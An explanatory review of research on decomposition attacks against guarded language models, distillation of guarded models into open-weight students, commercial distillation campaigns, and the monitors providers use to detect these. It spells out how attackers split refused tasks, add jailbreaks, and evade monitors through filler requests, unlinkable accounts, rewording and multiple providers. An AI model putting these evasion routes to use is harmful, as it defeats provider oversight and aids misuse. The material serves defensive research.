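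The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the gain. Guessing among four options gets 25% right, so the best jailbreak's 1.3% reflects GPT-5's refusals, not what an attacker knows. The uplift formula instead starts from the weak model's own score, which the filter holds near 25%, and gives a gain of roughly 26 points. A little of that gain came from splitting the task, since Qwen2.5 7B scored between 27.6% and 33.2% when it played every part, including the guarded model's. The remaining 17 to 23 points came from GPT-5's answers.

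By contrast, o3-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, answered 77.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The frontier models that the designers used as a filter refused these questions, but o3-mini mostly didn't, so an attacker with access to it would have had no reason to split the task. In a separate test with questions that a strong model answers freely, splitting lowered the attacker's accuracy, as expected from the losses at each handover.

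Together, the two results give a rough idea of what GPT-5's refusals achieved. GPT-5 is more capable than o3-mini, so without refusals it would presumably have scored at least o3-mini's 77.7%. If so, the refusals lowered the attacker's score by at least 27 points, since he got 50.6% by decomposing the task. Decomposition recovered about half of the distance from guessing to o3-mini's score. The refusals therefore gave some protection even against an attacker who had found a way around them, but much less while o3-mini was available and answered the same questions directly.

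### When the weak model isn't very weak

Qwen2.5 7B is small enough to run on a personal computer. The designers also tried the attack with four much larger open-weight models. Each model splits the questions into six parts and combines the answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the same 50 biology questions.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
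| Qwen2.5 72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |

Qwen2.5 72B alone scored 68%, above the 50.6% that its small relative reached with GPT-5's help. An attacker who can run or rent a model of that size does better using it alone than combining a small model with a strong one. Combination can still improve on the large model's own performance. With Google's Gemini 2.5 as the strong model, the two Qwen models gained 12 and 20 points. With GPT-5, one gained nothing and the other gained 10 points, with an uncertainty of about five or six points on each.

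The gains for Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B look far larger, at 26 to 47 points, but those two models refused some of the questions when asked directly, which lowered the scores they got on their own. An attacker who trained the refusals away would start from a higher score and gain less from the guarded model. The Qwen rows therefore better show how much a guarded model adds to a capable and compliant one.

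The designers argue that a guarded model could help even an attacker who has an equally good model of his own, because the guarded model's provider may run it on much faster machines or connect it to tools and private data that he lacks. In their example, the attacker's own copy produces one token a second and the provider's produces 100. That speed is a real advantage for a task that requires a long search through possible plans, but another company's hosted model could also supply it.

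Attackers can also improve the method. With Mixtral 8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the strong one, accuracy rose with the number of sub-questions. Training Qwen2.5 7B to write better sub-questions, using 700 examples about harmless exam questions, improved the attack when a strong model supplied the answers but made no difference when none did. When a guarded model refused a sub-question, a jailbreak aimed at that sub-question helped a little. On an easier set of 126 biology questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the guarded model, accuracy was 40% with direct questions, 84% with splitting, and 87% with splitting plus jailbreaks.

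The attack worked less well in computer security, where the designers found only 15 suitable questions. Guarded models refuse security questions less often, so an attacker gains less by bypassing them. The designers also used BSD to test whether a provider can detect the splitting, and found this harder than detecting jailbreaks.

### What the scores stand for

A language model graded the outputs in three of the four 2024 experiments. GPT-4 read each program and judged whether it would work and whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Jones and colleagues say that expert grading would have been expensive, with 12,000 outputs to assess for the software experiment alone, and that even some of the authors struggled to judge correctness without a model's help. They argue that grading errors should affect pairs and single models alike, and that GPT-4 rates the pair higher even though the same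 weak model writes the final output in both cases.

That defence is incomplete, because when a strong model supplies the starting program, the final output contains more of its polished code, and a grader that reads code without running it may reward the polish. The image experiment is reassuring because the researchers labelled the pictures themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one, and the pair still won clearly. A grader would have to be very biased to turn 3.3% into 42.7%, but a much smaller bias could turn 10.8% into 21.5%.

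*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) compares strong models on 600 harmful aims, using the same weak models for splitting and recombining each time. Four language models judge which of two results would help an attacker more. This isolates the effect of the strong model better than the 2024 design did, but ranking two results doesn't show whether either would work. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) avoids this problem by using 91 refused tasks whose success a program can check.

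The tasks are also synthetic, since language models wrote the programming problems, the hacking tasks and the BSD questions. Jones and colleagues found that such questions vary less than those people would write, though enough to tell the models apart. For BSD, models also helped to settle the answers, so a high score shows that the attacker agrees with strong models about biology, but not that it is right in places where those models are wrong.

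According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, automated question tests are reproducible and broad but poorly reflect the interactive, step-by-step nature of real misuse, while human uplift trials measure marginal uplift directly. In one such trial, from March 2026, novices worked on biosecurity tasks with several frontier models, while a comparison group had only internet search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study, in which 527 people without expert knowledge wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 67 specialists judged them. Plans are closer to real misuse than test answers are, though nobody carried these out. Neither study was designed to measure what a guarded model adds for someone who already has a weaker model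 without safeguards, which is the comparison that matters here.

Jones and colleagues note that an attacker who can already produce the malicious output gains nothing in their framework, since he could have any model copy it. A competent programmer, for example, can plant a flaw in a class exercise without help. They argue that the result still matters when the attacker wants to automate the work, and so must fix his strategy in advance and run it many times, and when the models can do things that no human attacker could. Their experiments mostly test the automated case and are good evidence for it. A 43% success rate is enough for a fraudster or spammer who needs thousands of passable outputs.

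For a novice who needs one correct result, the hard part is the test *r*. The threat model assumes the attacker already has it, which is realistic for some tasks because he can run a script or look at a picture. But a novice in biology who gets half of his questions right doesn't know which half. If a project depended on five such answers in a row and he couldn't check any of them, he would get all five right about 3% of the time at an accuracy of 50.6%, and about 29% of the time at 78%, the score of Qwen2.5 72B with GPT-5. An expert could catch many of the wrong answers, but he needs the models less.

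## Training a weak model on a guarded model's harmless answers

An attacker who combines two models needs the guarded one for every new task, so its developer can stop him by closing his account. He can end that dependence by asking the guarded model many harmless questions and training an open-weight model on the answers. He then needs only the open-weight model, which he can run on his own machines and give to others, so closing his account would no longer stop him.

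Engineers call this technique distillation, with the guarded model as the teacher and the weak model as the student. Developers routinely use it on their own models to make small, cheap ones. It is useful to an attacker only if harmless answers make the student better at harmful tasks. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues tested whether they do in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026). Most of these researchers worked at Anthropic, and one, Erik Jones, had led the research on splitting tasks between models.

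### An experiment in chemistry

The eight test tasks came from a hazardous area of chemistry, and Anthropic had used them in earlier tests of its classifiers. The researchers chose four open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 2 27B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. They used versions that refuse nothing, which others had already posted online. In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a guarded model, answered 5,000 questions about harmless chemistry, and the researchers trained each open-weight model on the answers.

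The researchers had left out any subject that looked useful for weapons, so even a more accurate filter would have had no reason to block the answers. A real attacker wouldn't be so careful and might gain more.

A weak model might also improve from training on any chemistry text, whatever its source. To check this, the researchers trained other copies of the weak models on free chemistry textbooks, which represent what an attacker could get without a guarded model. They trained a third set on answers the weak models had written themselves. The amounts of text were broadly similar, with 9.7 million tokens from Claude, 14 million from the textbooks and 7 to 9 million from the weak models. The researchers also kept test answers to a similar length, because longer answers tend to score better whether or not they are more accurate.

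### How well the scores measure an answer

Nobody carried out any of the tasks, so the results depend on how well the scoring separates good answers from bad ones. Anthropic's earlier method was a rubric that counts how many expected technical keywords appear in an answer. An answer can contain the right words and still include a mistake that ruins the procedure. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore added a second method, the anchored comparison, in which a strong language model compares each answer with several reference answers, one stage of the work at a time. Scores run from 0 to 8, and a 4 means the answer is as good as the references.

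To check both methods, human experts judged 120 pairs of answers covering four of the eight tasks. The anchored comparison agreed with the experts' choice 88% of the time. The keyword rubric agreed 75% of the time, barely better than the 72% from always choosing the longer answer. The researchers also planted realistic mistakes in good answers. The anchored comparison lowered the score for about half of the mistakes, and the rubric for about one in ten.

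In another check, the researchers scored published, expert-vetted procedures for harmless chemistry. These contained about 40% of the rubric's keywords, no more than Llama 3.3 70B's answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained 82%. The anchored comparison gave a more sensible order, with scores of 4.6 for the published procedures, 2.6 for Claude and 0.8 for Llama.

The anchored scores are the better evidence, though a grader that misses half of the planted mistakes will still overrate some wrong answers. In the same check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strong model the study measures its gains against, scored well below a correct procedure.

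### How much of the gap closes

The study reports its main results as performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between a weak and a strong model that the weak model closes after training:

performance gap recovered = (trained weak model − original weak model) / (strong model − original weak model)

Suppose the original weak model scores 1.0, the strong model 3.0, and the weak model 1.8 after training. Training has closed 0.8 of a gap of 2.0, so the result is 40%. This is a share of the gap, not of tasks completed, so if the strong model is usually wrong, a trained model that closes 40% of the gap will usually be wrong too. The result is negative if training makes the weak model worse, and above 100% if the trained model outscores the strong model.

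The researchers calculated this figure for each of the eight tasks and averaged the results. On the anchored comparison, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. Training on textbooks or on the weak models' own answers gave small gains or made the models worse. Under the keyword rubric, the gain for Llama 3.3 70B was much higher, at 61.5%, perhaps because a model trained on another model's answers picks up vocabulary more easily than accuracy.

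When Claude 4 Opus, a newer and stronger model, supplied the answers, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the gap between its original score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Using the same reference model for every teacher keeps the results comparable, because a better teacher could otherwise raise the student's score but lower its percentage. For example, suppose that Llama scores 1.0 before training and 2.4 after training on answers from Opus, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 3.0 and Claude 4 Opus 4.0. Llama has then recovered 70% of the gap to Sonnet but only 47% of the gap to Opus. The 71.1% therefore means that Llama came fairly close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models less than a year earlier, but not that it came within 30% of Claude 4 Opus. On one of the eight tasks, Llama did much better than Sonnet.

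Both experiments trained Llama 3.3 70B and changed only the teacher. In tests with successive models from Anthropic and from OpenAI, each new release was a better teacher than the last. A developer who judges an open-weight model safe at release may therefore be wrong a year later, because training on answers from other companies' guarded models can make it more capable.

### What limits the gain

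How much the weak model gains depends heavily on the subject of the answers. The hazardous tasks mostly concerned organic chemistry, the chemistry of carbon compounds. Kaunismaa and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write training material on several subjects and measured how much of the gap Llama 3.3 70B recovered after training on each.

| Training material from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap recovered by Llama 3.3 70B |
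|---|---|
| Inorganic chemistry | 11.2% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| Organic chemistry, without synthesis | 28.6% |
| Organic synthesis (making compounds), harmless | 33.7% |
| Harmful chemistry | 50.9% |

The standard errors on the harmless subjects are about four or five points, so the order of biology and inorganic chemistry means little. The figure for harmless organic synthesis is slightly below the earlier 38.8% because the researchers put together the two sets of questions differently. But the drop from organic synthesis to inorganic chemistry is much too large to be chance, and it is evidence that the student learned some chemistry, since answers on distant subjects had much the same length and layout but helped far less. At most, about a third of the gain from organic synthesis could come from style or general practice.

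This is moderately good news for developers, who would need to restrict only the subjects closest to the danger, but those subjects also have many honest users. The effect persisted when the training answers came from a classifier-guarded version of Claude, even though that system refused nearly all ordinary chemistry questions in one test.

The last two rows of the table show what the safeguards achieved. An attacker restricted to harmless answers recovered 33.7% of the gap, while one with harmful answers from the same teacher recovered 50.9%, so the restriction cut the gain by about a third. That reduction is worthwhile, but a better teacher more than offset it, since harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus improved Llama more than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The study didn't measure how much harmful answers from Claude 4 Opus would have improved Llama, so this comparison can't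 establish how effective that model's safeguards were.

The study also doesn't compare against stronger open-weight models, which an attacker could use directly or to train the weak model. The gain that only a guarded model can provide is therefore probably smaller than the gain over textbooks, and is probably largest for recent abilities that no open-weight model has matched.

All of these results come from written answers in one field. In their slides on the work, Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues list other fields as an open question, especially ones that depend more on knowledge, such as biology.

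### Commercial copying

Companies also use distillation, on a far larger scale, to copy their competitors. A company that trains its coding assistant on a rival's answers may be breaking the rival's terms of service, but it wants a good product at low cost, not help with fraud or weapons. Commercial copying matters for misuse mainly because attackers can also use the resulting models if the company releases the weights.

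In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, it attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies, including over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and over 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and over 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. It also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies.

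OpenAI made similar accusations. In February it wrote to members of a House of Representatives committee that it had evidence of DeepSeek trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). On 30 September it announced that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, whose core group it linked to Moonshot (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation.

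The American government sided with the developers. Just Security, in *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, describes two steps it took in April. A House committee approved a bill under which the government would publish a list of companies that copy American models and could sanction them. A day later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memo describing "industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies, called distillation the "critical core" of their model development, and said the Chinese government "likely" knew about it.

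That last claim goes further than the published evidence. The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect a lot of data and get only part of its progress from it. The agencies also write that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Oddly, the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. Later revisions of DeepSeek's models might explain this, but the advisory doesn't mention any. EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

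At meetings in July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation is a standard method and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitments, according to an American official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article says Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry with Beijing's encouragement. It also notes that distillation is legal and common in other countries, and that the method cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

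### From copied models to misuse

Anthropic argues that commercial copying spreads dangerous abilities because a student model doesn't inherit its teacher's safeguards. Kratsios went further in his memo, writing that distillation allows foreign companies to "deliberately strip security protocols", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. That wording suggests that copying removes existing safeguards, but a student's refusals depend mostly on what its own developer does. A company that copies a rival's coding ability can still train its model to refuse harmful requests. Copying makes weak safeguards more dangerous because it makes the model behind them more capable.

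How much more dangerous the weak model becomes depends on whether the copied abilities carry over to harmful subjects. Anthropic says that in its own research a distilled model gained dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about either. It gives no figures, and the claim seems to conflict with the rapid drop in gains between subjects that Kaunismaa and colleagues measured. But their chemistry experiment used a few thousand answers, while the commercial campaigns collected millions of exchanges and sought reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. A model that learns to reason better could plausibly improve at nearly everything. Nobody has published a test of this at commercial scale, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

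The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Z.ai came closest to a dangerous ability. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried Claude Fable, which has stronger hacking safeguards, and gave up. Anthropic says that Z.ai's employees then chose two other models expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai allegedly collected answers to hacking exercises from one of them, another American company's best model, and used the other, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to grade the answers. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the American government's testing centre later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

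If Anthropic's account is right, the safeguards on Fable worked, but Z.ai still got useful material from models with weaker safeguards, and anyone can now download the resulting model, GLM-5.3. Anthropic is a competitor, though, and nobody has shown how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from copying. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment in October, The Straits Times reported in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

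Developers can make copying harder. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new measures had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. It had restricted access to Claude's reasoning traces, banned tens of thousands of accounts and begun requiring identity checks in suspicious cases. It put the rate of wrongly blocked requests below 0.1%. Anthropic also said that it expected a long contest and had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences.

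Copiers can also switch to another developer's model. IBTimes UK relayed an anonymously sourced report that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls, but no public technical records support it. Companies can also buy conversations other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct collection, and Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime has done it.

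Measures against commercial copying may do little to stop someone who wants to train a student model for misuse. Hiding the reasoning traces doesn't prevent him from collecting ordinary answers, which were enough in the chemistry experiment. He also needs far fewer answers than a commercial copier. The main experiment used 5,000, about one for every 30,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

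## What a single provider can detect

An attacker who splits a task, or who trains a weak model on a guarded model's harmless answers, still has to send the guarded model's provider a series of requests. Each request may look harmless on its own, but the provider keeps records, and the whole series may reveal the attack. Detection therefore depends on which requests the provider can examine together.

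### Judging each request alone

Most safeguards are stateless, meaning they check each request on its own. This is enough when the request itself reveals a harmful aim, but it fails when attackers and honest users ask for the same thing. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a model for a program that emails everyone on a list, and one of them is planning a fraud. A stateless filter can allow all of these requests, block all of them, or block some at random. A more accurate filter won't help, because nothing in the request separates the fraudster from the people sending newsletters.

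In practice, split requests do leave some traces. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025), which introduced the BSD benchmark, measured how easily a classifier could find these traces. The researchers split up the BSD questions, which guarded models refuse, and an older set of questions on hazardous subjects, which guarded models almost always answer. The classifier then had to tell which set each sub-question came from, and the researchers repeated the test with jailbreak prompts made from the two sets.

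AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split questions. After training on a fifth of the prompts, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on split questions. That training favoured the defender, since the examples came from the same attack the classifier was then tested on. Even so, on split questions it rated the harmless prompt as more suspicious than the harmful one in about one comparison in four.

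A perfect score may not be possible on this test. Each sub-question was given the same label as the original question, so the sub-questions labeled harmful probably included some whose answers are in any textbook. Splitting a question into more parts also made the parts look more like ordinary questions.

### Keeping a record of each user

A stateful defence judges requests together with earlier ones. The simplest version in the 2025 study checked each user's most recent requests. It worked when half of those requests were harmful, but an attacker could send enough harmless requests that the harmful ones were no longer among the most recent. Brown and colleagues therefore selected the 30 most suspicious requests from each user's history of up to 400 and had a language model judge those. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller trained classifier, it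 rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

Harmful requests are rare, so even a good detector raises many false alarms. When one request in 1,000 was harmful and the researchers set the detector to catch 90% of the harmful ones, only 0.3% of its flags were correct if it judged each request separately. Keeping a record for each user raised this to 14%, but about six flags in seven were still wrong. The paper calls the share of wrong flags a false positive rate, a term that normally means the share of honest users flagged, so these figures don't show how many honest users would be flagged. A provider could use such flags to choose accounts for closer review, but they are wrong too often to justify automatic bans.

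*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) deals with harmless filler requests by recording what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious each request looks. Experts list in advance the components of each known type of attack. The system ticks off a component when the user receives it, and flags the user once they have a set share of any list. Repeated or unrelated requests leave the record unchanged. However, the system can only recognise attacks whose components experts have listed, and it may flag an honest user who collects the same components.

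Their experiments also show why the record has to cover more than one conversation. They tested nine models on two harmful projects, in 1,080 runs, and counted a run as a success if the attacker obtained at least half of the project's components. Attackers succeeded in 18.7% of runs when they asked for everything at once, 26% when they spread the requests over one conversation, and 37.4% when they used a new conversation for each request. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed little more in separate conversations than in one.

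Both defences assume that the provider can trace an attacker's requests to one user. Isak and Dressman leave the case of attackers with several accounts to future work. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes effort and money and may itself look unusual.

### Connecting separate accounts

Linkage is a provider's ability to tell that separate requests or accounts belong to one actor. When account details don't show this, the content of the requests might. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on hacking exercises in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

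The researchers first built an attack for the monitor to catch. A weaker open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, was given the whole objective and divided the work among GPT-5.2 agents, giving each a narrow task. The weaker model solved none of the exercises with a standard set-up and 37 to 40% with the agents' help. At modest false-alarm rates, an ordinary monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly every attempt to split a task within a conversation, but only 20% of these attacks.

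The new monitor gives every request a suspicion score and converts its text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups the request with similar ones from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Few requests need this last step, so about 99% of traffic is hardly delayed.

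The researchers hid the attacks among ordinary conversations with chatbots and coding assistants. With 100 honest conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, each while refusing something in 1.47% of honest conversations. With ten honest conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught more than 80% of campaigns but interrupted at least 2.35% of honest conversations. The new monitor's advantage shrank as the proportion of honest traffic grew, and a large commercial service probably has far more than 100 honest conversations for each harmful one.

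These figures count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. That is a generous standard, because the attacker may already have what he needs or may try again. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent working through a split task typically does some harm, such as gaining access to credentials, several requests before it completes the task. Early detection therefore matters, and the clustering monitor caught campaigns about 30% earlier than the ordinary one.

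Six people who knew fully how the monitor worked then attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found that rewording could scatter one campaign over several clusters and delay its detection, and the researchers changed the design in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attack under different accounts. Brown and colleagues say that the monitor does not solve the problem, and that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still partly complete the task.

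*TwinGate* (Sun, Li, et al., 2026) assumes that the provider has no trustworthy account information. It trains one program to place the pieces of a harmful aim close together even when their subjects differ, and uses a second, left untrained, to avoid grouping in honest users who merely share a topic. On the paper's own collection of 3.62 million requests, the system caught over 76% of harmful aims and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of honest requests.

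Results like these depend heavily on which honest requests the test includes. A conversation about booking a flight is easy to tell apart from a step in a computer intrusion. A security engineer who needs the same step for her job is harder to tell apart from an intruder, and neither the chats nor the coding sessions in these tests were chosen to include many people like her.

### Who pools the answers

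*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, an August 2026 paper also led by Bowen Sun, makes that comparison. It examines how well any defence could do against an attacker whose accounts the provider cannot connect.

The paper groups requests in two ways. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example through an account, their timing or their network route. An access coalition is a party that can pool all the answers it receives. Someone with five accounts that the provider can't connect is one access coalition spread over five linkable groups, while an office that shares an account is one linkable group that may contain several coalitions.

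Whether requests lead to harm depends on who is working together, but the provider sees only the accounts and their requests. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of a harmful program. The accounts may belong to one attacker, or to three strangers who each need their piece for honest work. If the requests, their timing and the account details are the same in both cases, any rule based on those records must make the same decisions in both. The researchers prove that further analysis of the same records doesn't help, whether it uses draft answers, suspicion scores, summaries or a retrained model.

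To find the limit for all such rules, they imagine an ideal defender. It has the full history of requests, exact labels for the linkable groups, unlimited computing power and, optionally, perfect knowledge of what each answer would enable a user to do. It lacks only the knowledge of who pools the answers. No real monitor restricted to the same records can do better.

Consider first an attacker who asks for each piece once, and whose requests look exactly like honest ones for the same piece. If the defender blocks his request half the time, it must also block the honest ones half the time. The attacker needs every piece, though, so the defender can concentrate on the one that the fewest honest people want. If 10, 20 and 50 honest users want the three pieces, blocking every request for the first piece stops the attack and costs 10 honest refusals. Blocking it half the time costs five on average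 and lets the attack succeed half the time. Across many tasks, the lowest attack success the defender can guarantee is

attack success = 1 − *B* / *D*

where *B* is the number of honest requests the defender is willing to block and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task. The paper's dataset has 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces that attackers need, and *D* is 1,998, or 17.5% of them. A provider willing to block only 1%, about 114 requests, would leave attack success at about 94%.

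### When honest users are recognisable

That result changes if the provider can recognise its honest users. Suppose most honest users who ask for a sensitive piece are established customers who ask for it often, while attackers use new accounts. The provider can then serve the regular customers and refuse newcomers. On the same dataset, this reduces the share of matching honest requests it must refuse to stop every attack from 17.5% to about 0.8%.

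If honest users also arrive through fresh accounts, a new account is no longer a useful signal and the cost returns to 17.5%. The researchers also sampled arrangements between these extremes. With 1% of the matching requests blocked, the median attack success was 80%, and most arrangements fell between 36% and 91%. A useful defence can therefore exist, but whether a provider has one depends on its customers' habits, which may differ greatly between a service sold to companies and one that anybody can join in a minute.

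Retries remove most of the advantage. To stop an attacker who may ask again after a refusal, the defender has to refuse every attempt he makes and do the same to honest users who look like him. In the favourable case, where blocking 0.8% was enough, a provider limited to blocking 1% of honest requests lets 37% of attacks succeed if everyone may try twice, and 92% if everyone may try 16 times. Part of this increase comes from counting each refusal of an honest user separately. If the provider instead counts each blocked honest task once, the number of tries does not affect the formula.

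The attacker also learns from refusals which kinds of request get through, but the provider can't tell from a refusal whether it has stopped an attacker or an honest user. In simulations, median success was 47.2% for an attacker who never adapted and 99.4% for one who learned only from which requests got through.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

The researchers then tested working defences on 91 programming tasks with harmful aims, run only in a closed environment. Commercial models refused each whole task, and a local model without refusals could not complete any of them alone. The tasks needed 365 different pieces, and the guarded service answered each one when it was requested separately. Language models wrote 11,393 honest requests set in harmless contexts, which counted as matches only if their answers passed the same tests as the attacker's pieces. To represent all other users, the researchers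 used 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT.

A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of the matched honest requests and at most 0.5% of the ordinary ones. The table shows the results on the main set of test tasks when the attacker had one try at each piece.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched honest requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
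| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word patterns in a single request | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Safety classifier on a single request | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| Version of the system by Sun and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts, after Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Language model with descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
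| Language model reading a neutral record of capabilities | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Perfect knowledge of every piece, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

Each of the ten policies either breaks a limit or lets nearly every attack through. The best policy within both limits reduced attack success by only 2.4 points. On task families new to the defences, with plenty of matched honest requests, every policy within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first try and all of them by the second.

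The monitors could mostly identify what people were asking for. Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for sensitive pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance, for separating the original attack requests from matched honest ones after the researchers removed a standard opening that appeared only in the honest requests. Better language understanding would therefore have helped little.

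The test is too harsh on some designs because it used weaker versions than the originals. All the language-model judges used one small model with two billion parameters, and they read at most 400 characters of each request. Brown and colleagues had used a much stronger judge. The tested version of *TwinGate* also read only a small part of each request, but it still had no acceptable setting after the researchers fixed this.

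A more basic objection is that the benchmark makes attackers indistinguishable from honest users by design. The researchers kept the text and visible accounts fixed and varied which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker. This is the right way to test the theory, but it doesn't show how often real attackers are this hard to distinguish. In the two-month exercise described above, even people who knew how the monitor worked reused their own material and left patterns across accounts. The 100% figures are a fair estimate for a careful, patient attacker, but results for a careless one would probably be closer to the clustering results.

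A subject that few honest people ask about should be easier to defend than ordinary programming. When the researchers kept only as many matched honest requests as attack requests, the running summary limited attack success on the unfamiliar tasks to 40% on the first try, though it rose to 84% by the fifth.

### What false blocks cost

The share of all honest requests that a provider wrongly blocks is

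total share blocked = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *p* is the share of honest requests that touch a sensitive capability, *m* is the share of those that the provider blocks, and *b* is the share of other honest requests that it blocks. Suppose *p* is 2%, and the provider blocks 1% of the sensitive requests and 0.5% of the rest:

0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0051

Wrongful refusals affect 0.51% of honest requests, or 5,100 in every million. Only 200 of these requests are sensitive, and the other 4,900 are unrelated to the danger. If the refusals fell evenly on everyone, someone who sends 50 requests a day would get one about every four days.

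The formula can also understate the harm of a drastic policy. The policy with perfect knowledge stopped every attack while blocking 22.3% of matched honest requests and no ordinary ones. If 2% of requests again touch sensitive capabilities, this comes to about 4,500 wrongful refusals per million requests, fewer than the milder policy causes. But all of them would fall within that 2%, so people who do security work would lose more than a fifth of their requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* reports the two rates separately for this reason.

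A provider might still accept that trade in a narrow field where a successful attack could kill many people and the honest users are few enough to vet individually. It would be a poor trade for general programming. In either case the provider would need near-perfect knowledge of which pieces matter, which no real monitor has.

### Several providers and a local model

The attacker can also divide his requests among several companies instead of using only one guarded service. Unless the companies share information, none of them can link his accounts, so he doesn't have to disguise the connection. Even a company with excellent records of its own customers has evidence of only part of the campaign.

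Suppose a harmful project has six components and each provider flags any user who has collected four from it. An attacker who gets all six from one provider under one account will be flagged. If he makes two on his own machine and gets two from each of two providers, neither provider sees more than two. The providers could catch him by combining their records, which would show four, but he could avoid that by making three components himself.

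No provider has a record of the components an attacker makes himself, and these are likely to be the most incriminating. In the 2026 experiment by Brown and colleagues, for instance, the open-weight model held the full objective, and the monitor had access only to what the GPT-5.2 agents received. Training a weak model on harmless answers makes detection harder still, because the requests may never combine into a harmful task, and the provider can judge them only by their number and subject.

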